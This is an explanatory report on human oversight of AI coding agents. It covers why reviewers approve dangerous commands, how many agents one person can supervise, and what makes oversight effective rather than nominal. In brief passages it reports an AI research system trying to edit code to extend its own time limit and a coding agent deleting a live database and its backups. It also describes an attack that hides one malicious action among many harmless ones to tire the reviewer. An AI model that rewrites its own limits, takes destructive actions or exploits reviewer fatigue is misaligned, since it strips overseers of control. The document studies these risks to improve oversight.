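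A slow recovery from a failure does not show which kind of loss caused it. Suppose a developer on the invented team takes 30 minutes to repair a fault in month 1 and 90 minutes to repair a similar one in month 6, both times without an agent's help. The developer may not know what the agents had changed, or may be out of practice. To distinguish these, the team could compare the developer's times on two equally difficult faults in unfamiliar code, one in each month. The developer would not know about recent changes in either case, so a longer time in month 6 would suggest lost skill, while similar times would suggest that the developer had mainly lost track of the agents' work.

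## Why do people approve actions they should have stopped?

Before people can take over from an agent, they have to notice that it is doing something wrong. People approve nearly every permission prompt, even though seeing an action before it happens should make problems easy to notice. In one large experiment, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

Psychologists have studied four causes of mistaken approvals. Attention fades during long monitoring sessions, people check a system less when it performs consistently, they trust a machine's output over other evidence, and they overlook rare events. The remedy depends on the cause. A break may help a tired developer, but it does little for one who missed a dangerous command because the previous 500 were harmless.

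### Attention fades on a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for German U-boats. They were well trained and had every reason to care, but *Workload Transition* describes how they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

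In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's test. Participants watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between. They missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes, and their performance stayed low, but the break restored it completely.

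Another group had to wait for a telephone message while keeping a two-hour watch. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it rose sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Tired observers could still do better, so Shalev goes a little too far in concluding that maintaining performance over long periods is beyond human capacity.

Mackworth's observers mostly watched, much like the invented team's developer in month 4, who reads along while the agent works. Answering prompts is different because the agent waits for the developer. Fading attention therefore better explains the problems people miss while watching than the dangerous commands they approve.

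### Complacency towards a steady system

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the classic experiment on complacency, tested 40 people on a simulated flight over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others.

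After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant level of reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. Some of these routines were consistently unreliable, so people may relax with a system that behaves predictably even if it isn't very good.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently recognize a malfunction, so when they missed failures, it was probably because steering and managing fuel distracted them. Running five agents could also distract the invented team's developers in month 6.

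Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that mistakes often attributed to complacency may instead come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, which depends on the case, their skills and the computer's design. Calling these mistakes "complacency" makes them sound like a character flaw. The flight experiment is consistent with this view. Someone with three tasks who checks the automated one least often may be dividing their attention sensibly, but will still miss some failures.

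### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges were correct.

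A permission prompt can lead to two errors. Someone who relies on the prompt's one-line description can approve a harmful command even though the command itself is visible. A developer who trusts the agent to point out risks may assume that a command without a warning is safe.

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. For example, a developer who never opens the agent's log is complacent. One who opens it, sees a warning and accepts the agent's assurance that the warning is harmless shows automation bias. In both cases, the developer gives too little attention to the available evidence.

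The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Experts may still be more likely than beginners to understand the result of a check, even if they are just as inclined to skip it.

### Rare dangers are easy to miss

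People also miss things more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people become more willing to answer that no target is there, because that answer is nearly always right, while their ability to tell a target from its surroundings does not decline. The same could happen with prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, answering "yes" without reading is correct the other 999 times. A developer who answers 40 prompts a day would see a dangerous command about once every 25 working days.

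Searching a picture differs from reading a command, so the 30% figure may not apply to prompts. Rarity is also hard to separate from the other causes. Mackworth's skips were about as rare as the rarest tools, so his observers faced both a long watch and a rare target. A developer who has used a dependable agent all day could be affected by all four causes at once.

### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

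The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, alongside its decision to make auto mode the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in any session.

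The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
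| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check blocked 937 commands, and adding the testers' decisions would have raised that only to 943. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the check allowed, but would have caught about 16 at their overall block rate of 13.6%. The commands that got past the check may therefore have been harder for people to recognize too, which makes a human reviewer a weaker backstop than that overall rate would imply.

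Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like fading attention or growing complacency, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have approved prompts faster from the start. Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so session length can't be the main explanation. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

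The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated could have had the opposite effect. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers catch in their own work. The finding that the check catches more than developers do is more reliable, because even developers four times as good as the testers would catch only about 54%, well below the check's 89%.

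Another weakness is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, meaning how often they blocked harmless commands. Someone who rejected about one prompt in seven at random would have scored roughly 14% without noticing any danger. The check needs a false-alarm rate too, because one that blocked everything would score 100%. At Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions included a block. The check evidently doesn't block everything there, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were mistakes.

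Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Willison, who has often written about the risks of coding agents, accepts the company's main point that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops prompt injection.

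### What people approve in real projects

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many do so by reflex, but the figure alone is weak evidence for this. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97%.

Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval is more revealing, because it suggests that they are quite willing to object when they have read something. Part of the gap must have another cause, however, since people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while a command to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with.

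Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

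These percentages apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share their data. Users also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is therefore weaker than the experiment as evidence that the check is better. But it shows that people let serious harm through in real projects, where they had something to lose.

### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

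Many developers have moved from approving commands to reviewing results, where the same causes can operate. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched their agents live. The researchers suspect that this was partly because the developers had split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. When they reviewed the results, they often relied on shortcuts. Besides treating passed tests as proof that code was correct, they did the following:

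- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They skimmed its summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted it on subjects they didn't know well.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to them. Another developer felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers.

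Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. That is fair, but the agent often writes the plans and summaries itself, and sometimes the tests too. A developer who relies on them can fall into automation bias even when reading carefully. Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

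### When the process looks reasonable

Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them find its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, with 12 people in each study. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

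In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which could account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price at one of them.

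For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the agent's record. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

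The difference in accuracy comes from just two judgments out of 48. The researchers' detailed figures also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface therefore helped them reject errors faster, but not more often, and made them more confident when they were wrong. This may be because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong.

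The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. It also differed from everyday use because participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task and free access to a browser. Several said they wouldn't normally put that much effort into checking.

### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, followed people's checks step by step as 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made an automatic test fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the test didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

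Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check:

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
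| Checked a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider how the code might be wrong.

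The four causes do not fully explain these results. Defects were common, appearing in two-thirds of the tasks, and the agent had no long record of success to make people complacent. Automation bias may have played a part when participants asked the agent to check itself, but many also lacked a good idea of what to test, which alertness alone would not have given them.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The results still fit the 2010 review's conclusion about expertise, since advanced programmers also missed many defects.

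Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that taking longer helps, because repairing a defect also takes time. Their confidence was almost the same in both cases. After the first three tasks, participants saw their results. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. A developer's assurance that a change looks fine may therefore be weak evidence that it is.

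The experiment used short exercises with planted defects, some much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task but only 8% in the hardest. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. The overall rate of 28 in 71 is therefore specific to these tasks.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive, since the second group had only six people. If larger studies confirm it, even a developer who has just caught an agent's mistake may go back to approving its work after one success.

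## How many agents can one person supervise?

The invented team started running five agents in month 6 without first working out whether one developer could supervise them all. Robotics researchers have a formula for estimating how many robots one person can direct at once. It is easy to apply to coding agents, but it can make five agents look more manageable than they are.

### Neglect time and fan-out

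In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it. An unattended robot tends to get less done as time passes, for example because it reaches an obstacle and stops. Its neglect time is how long it takes to fall below a level of performance chosen as acceptable. Its interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again.

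Suppose a coding agent works acceptably for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 15 minutes, so the agent takes up 3/15, or 20%, of a person's time, and five such agents take up all of it. This number of agents is the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the same formula differently. While one robot works unattended, the person can attend to others until the first robot's neglect time runs out. With a neglect time of 12 minutes and interactions of 3 minutes each, the person can attend to four others, for a total of five.

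Crandall and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound and apply it only to identical robots that don't affect one another's work. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. If one of the five coding agents can work unattended for only 5 minutes, the team fails this test, because the other four need a total of 12 minutes of attention. Coding agents can also interfere with each other's work. Fourteen of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' experiment had seen their agents make overlapping or conflicting edits.

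A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. An agent that took 24 minutes to do the same work would have a fan-out of nine instead of five, but the person would still manage only 20 interactions an hour, each followed by the same amount of work.

### Time lost before anyone responds

The basic formula assumes that the person responds as soon as an agent needs them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that predictions for drone operators also have to include waiting. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in course slides about the paper, list three kinds of wait. A drone waits while the operator works out what to do and does it, which is already part of interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with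 other drones, or because the operator has not yet noticed and understood its situation. The correction adds these last two waits to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting in each cycle, the coding example becomes 12 ÷ 6 + 1, which is three agents instead of five.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness was the main source of delay. They also examined management by exception, in which the automation carries on unless the operator objects. This should reduce queues and interactions, but the time operators took to notice a problem still lowered capacity by 36%. Giving agents more permission may therefore free up their supervisor less than one would expect from the number of prompts it removes.

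The correction is rough because it treats all waiting as time that occupies the person. That is right for the time a developer spends rereading a task to remember what it was about, but when one agent queues behind another, the developer is doing useful work.

### Five agents in month 6

Suppose the invented team's agents each work for 12 minutes per run. The developer then spends 3 minutes working out what the agent was doing and 3 minutes reviewing the result. Each run therefore takes 6 minutes of the developer's attention, so the developer can handle ten runs an hour, which three agents are enough to supply. The fourth and fifth agents only create a queue of finished work.

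The developer can keep all five agents busy only by cutting the total attention per run to 3 minutes. If regaining context still takes 3 minutes, the developer has no time left for the review.

An idle agent is easier to see than a shallow review, so the developer may well cut back on review. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues described being slow to notice that an agent needed attention as "wasting my agent's time". Several others found that agents had been stuck for a while on an unanswered question.

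### How busy is too busy?

Utilisation is the share of a person's working time that their tasks take up. At the basic formula's limit of five agents, the developer's utilisation is 100%, which works only if each agent finishes exactly when the developer becomes free. A common rule of thumb in human factors research is that performance starts to suffer when people are busy more than about 70% of the time. The exact threshold probably depends on the work, but problems are likely well before 100%.

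Agents don't finish on schedule. Suppose the 12 minutes of work and 3 minutes of attention are only averages, and that both vary at random. A standard queueing calculation, which assumes exponentially distributed times, then gives these results:

| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Average wait before the developer responds | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 |
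| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 |

The fifth agent adds less than half an agent's worth of work and makes every agent wait over a minute longer. The developer should stop at four under the 70% rule. The calculation leaves out the time the developer needs to regain context, so even four is a generous estimate.

### Measured fan-outs

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea through races with cash prizes, in which groups of eight people directed simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were active on average. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots could get around some obstacles, and "plan" robots worked out a route past any within range of their sensors.

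| Robot | Dense maze | More open maze | Dense maze on a smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounce | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plan | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Fan-out therefore depends on more than the robot. The same planning robots had a fan-out of nine in one maze and four in another with a worse display. Someone who comfortably supervises five agents on a tidy project may not be able to supervise five on a messy one.

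Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by letting a robot run until it got stuck. The results were consistently too long, because real users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robot with distant goals. The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* similarly argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables mix what the robot can do with how people behave. A team that took an agent's neglect time from a benchmark would run into the same problem.

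Estimates for automated vehicles and robots range from two to 12 per person, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. In that study, 24 people monitored three to nine simulated vehicles without having to control them. Coventry University reports that five was manageable. People who also had to help vehicles in difficulty could presumably handle fewer.

### Better tools for running several coding agents

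Long and colleagues tested whether software could help people supervise more coding agents. Their tool, ParallelPilot, plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a summary of each agent's work and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small coding tasks with the tool, and another 20 minutes for a similar set without it.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
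|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Felt their interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. The pattern fits Cummings and Mitchell's account of waiting, since a dashboard helps people notice an agent sooner but doesn't make its work easier to judge or correct. Two developers did not prefer the tool to their usual setup, and one of them was "scared of giving up control".

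Neither condition required participants to review or merge code. The 63% rise in tasks completed per minute therefore shows that people can keep more agents working, but not that they can check more agents' work. The researchers did only a light check to confirm that each change had been made. Participants also watched a five-minute video about supervising parallel agents before using the tool, and its advice may account for some of the gain. Six of the eight participants who started with the tool said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it.

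### Hidden errors and careless reviews

Neglect time depends on how someone judges whether performance is acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich warn that measures of current performance "can be very wrong", and give the example of a robot heading quickly towards its target down a dead end. A coding agent can similarly spend 12 minutes writing tidy code based on a misunderstanding. If nobody notices, those 12 minutes count as neglect time.

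Evidence from failed agent runs suggests that the gap between a mistake and its first visible sign can be large. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The median first mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was another 67% of the run. In a 12-minute run that followed these medians, the agent would go wrong after about 2 minutes and appear to be fine for another 8. An AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so these figures don't show how long agents usually work before making a mistake, but they do show that the time when trouble becomes visible is a poor estimate of when the mistake happened.

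A team could get a better estimate by closely inspecting a sample of finished runs and recording when the first serious error occurred in each. If agents that seemed fine for 12 minutes actually needed correction after 6 minutes on average, the basic fan-out would fall from five to three.

Interaction time can mislead in the same way. A developer who approves each result after 10 seconds has a fan-out of 73, because 72 such approvals fit into 12 minutes. A developer who reads everything has a fan-out of barely more than one. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an average adult reads about 5, so 12 minutes of continuous output would take well over an hour to read. The formula cannot determine how much checking is enough, so a team has to decide that before using it to choose a number of agents.

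### Can asking a person more often make an agent less safe?

If reviewers tire, each extra request can make them less reliable on the next. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A software guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%.

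A guard that sends too few actions lets dangerous ones through itself. One that sends too many wears out the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. The safest setting is in between:

| Requests before the reviewer starts to tire | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
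| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The model also leaves out recovery after a break, although Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. It assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation shows how more requests could reduce safety, but teams should not copy its 64% figure.

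An attacker could exploit the same mechanism by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success when the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, and no chance when it sent 26%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

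### How much review does a reliability target require?

A team could instead start from the reliability it needs and work out how much review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for 16 AI systems that audited patients' medical records. Each system answered 750 questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

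reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of the reviewer

The researchers chose each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. Two systems with almost the same accuracy on their own needed different amounts of review to meet a target of 76%:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
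| Share of answers sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted which answers were wrong. The formula implies that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. An agent whose confidence better predicts its errors can therefore save its supervisor more time than a slightly more accurate agent.

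The exact percentages are less reliable than the principle. Many systems used only a few confidence values, so their thresholds could be adjusted only in large steps, and both systems in the table ended up well above the target. Chatrath and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. This assumption and a 5-point safety margin largely explain why every system needed more than 90% of its answers reviewed to meet an 85% target.

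The difference in how much review the two systems need could decide whether one person can do the job. Suppose a clinic has 100 audits a day and each review takes 10 minutes. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer would be busy about 82% of the time with GPT-5.4, above the 70% rule of thumb, and 62% with Sonnet 5, below it. *READY or Not* assumes the reviewer is 90% accurate regardless of workload. If a heavy workload lowers accuracy, the reviewer working with GPT-5.4 is more likely to make mistakes, and GPT-5.4 also depends more on the reviewer being right.

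## When does human oversight exist only in name?

Human oversight is nominal when it exists in a policy or interface but would not stop a harmful action. An overworked reviewer, for example, may provide only nominal oversight despite having the job title, the dashboard and the stop button. Human control is effective when a person has demonstrated that they can notice a wrong action and prevent or reverse it in time. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what this ability requires, which overlap a good deal, but some arrangements would count as effective control under one account and not under another.

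### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognize a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
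- Self-control: they can decide on that action and carry it out, which may be impossible for someone who is exhausted or whose job is too dull to hold anyone's attention.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

How much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who wants to do the job properly.

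An overseer's motivation to do the job can depend on how someone else designed it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

Passi and Singh name four components of oversight: knowledge of what an agent can do and how it fails, observation of what it does, control over what it may do, and timely intervention. The first two correspond roughly to epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. Passi and Singh argue that companies tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

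In one biology lab, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, the result was close enough to pass the lab's check. A scientist who looked only at the result would have had full authority to reject it but would have seen no reason to.

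Control can also be weaker than it looks, because a limit gives an overseer little causal power if the agent can rewrite it. Passi and Singh describe a case in which experiments run by The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, exceeded a time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

### Control without anyone watching

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. Its two conditions concern the whole arrangement of people and machines rather than one overseer.

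The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both parts of the condition. The same could happen on a software team if the developer who wrote an allow-rule leaves responsibility to a reviewer who doesn't know the rule exists.

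On all three accounts, a person's presence is not enough. But the accounts would lead to different conclusions about a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon under meaningful human control, because it responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is clearly responsible. For Sterz and colleagues, the commander would fail as an overseer for lack of fitting intentions.

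They could also disagree about an agent that orders stock for a shop overnight from suppliers who don't accept cancellations. Suppose the manager set sensible limits, understands the agent and accepts responsibility for it. This could satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who don't require a person to be close to each action. Passi and Singh would find that the manager couldn't intervene in time, and Sterz and colleagues would find that the manager had no causal power over an order once the agent had placed it.

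Tracking can also reveal problems that approving each action would miss. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader might accept each refusal and still object to the pattern. Similarly, in autonomy creep, someone might accept each new permission an agent receives and still object to their combined effect.

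Baum and colleagues propose that people write down the agent's purposes, its limits, the values it should weigh and when it must ask for help. People would then inspect the agent's record and revise these terms. The proposal is philosophical and has not been tested. It also relies on somebody reading the record, which is one of the first things a busy team might stop doing.

### A necessary step that supplies no oversight

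Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a person whose approval a process needs to produce a result and a person who can correct a process that runs without them. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the change from the first role to the second comes between levels 5 and 6.

A person can be necessary for every result without affecting any of them. If a developer approves every command without reading it, the agent can't work without their clicks, but it does exactly what it would have done without the approval prompts. Baum and Laux therefore require a human overseer to be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces risk.

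Baum and Laux also classify human oversight as a corrective role by definition, which slightly oversimplifies it. A permission prompt gives a careful developer an excellent chance to stop a bad command, because the agent waits for an answer. Baum and Laux can account for this by treating the developer as having two roles at once, keeping the work moving and stopping it when necessary, and they warn that these roles can conflict.

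Corrective oversight can happen before, during or after the agent's work. A person who reviews the work afterwards can only change what the system does in future, unless the results have yet to take effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback first, so their feedback was used to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made a difference, even after the researchers improved the interface. They were qualified and read real conversations, but for most of the term they had almost no causal power over what the assistant did.

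### Is there enough time?

Passi and Singh's requirement of timely intervention can be written as a condition:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

The time available to intervene starts when the agent begins the wrong action. In the incident described earlier, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Suppose a developer is watching and takes 4 seconds to notice, 10 to understand and 2 to press stop. The developer would stop the agent after 16 seconds, when the data is already gone. Someone twice as fast would need 8 seconds and have only about one to spare.

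A permission prompt gives the developer as long as necessary to decide, because the agent waits before it starts. A separate backup kept for 30 days gives the team that long to notice that data is missing. But customers could still lose service in the meantime, so whether oversight exists only in name depends on which harm the team wants to prevent.

Suppose an agent drafts a contract over four days, and the client signs it at the end of the fourth. Eight hours in, the agent adds a clause that makes the client liable for unlimited damages, which leaves 88 hours to correct it. A lawyer who reads the draft once a day notices the clause within 24 hours, takes 2 hours to understand it and 1 hour to correct it, for a total of at most 27 hours. A lawyer who first opens the draft three hours before the signing finishes the correction 85 + 2 + 1 = 88 hours after the clause was added, which leaves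 no margin.

Even when a contract takes a long time to negotiate, the agent can do harm quickly. If it emails the other side on the second day and reveals the highest price the client would pay, the harm is irreversible as soon as the message arrives.

People can easily underestimate how long an overseer needs to understand what agents have done. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read it, which is too long to prevent any harm that becomes irreversible sooner.

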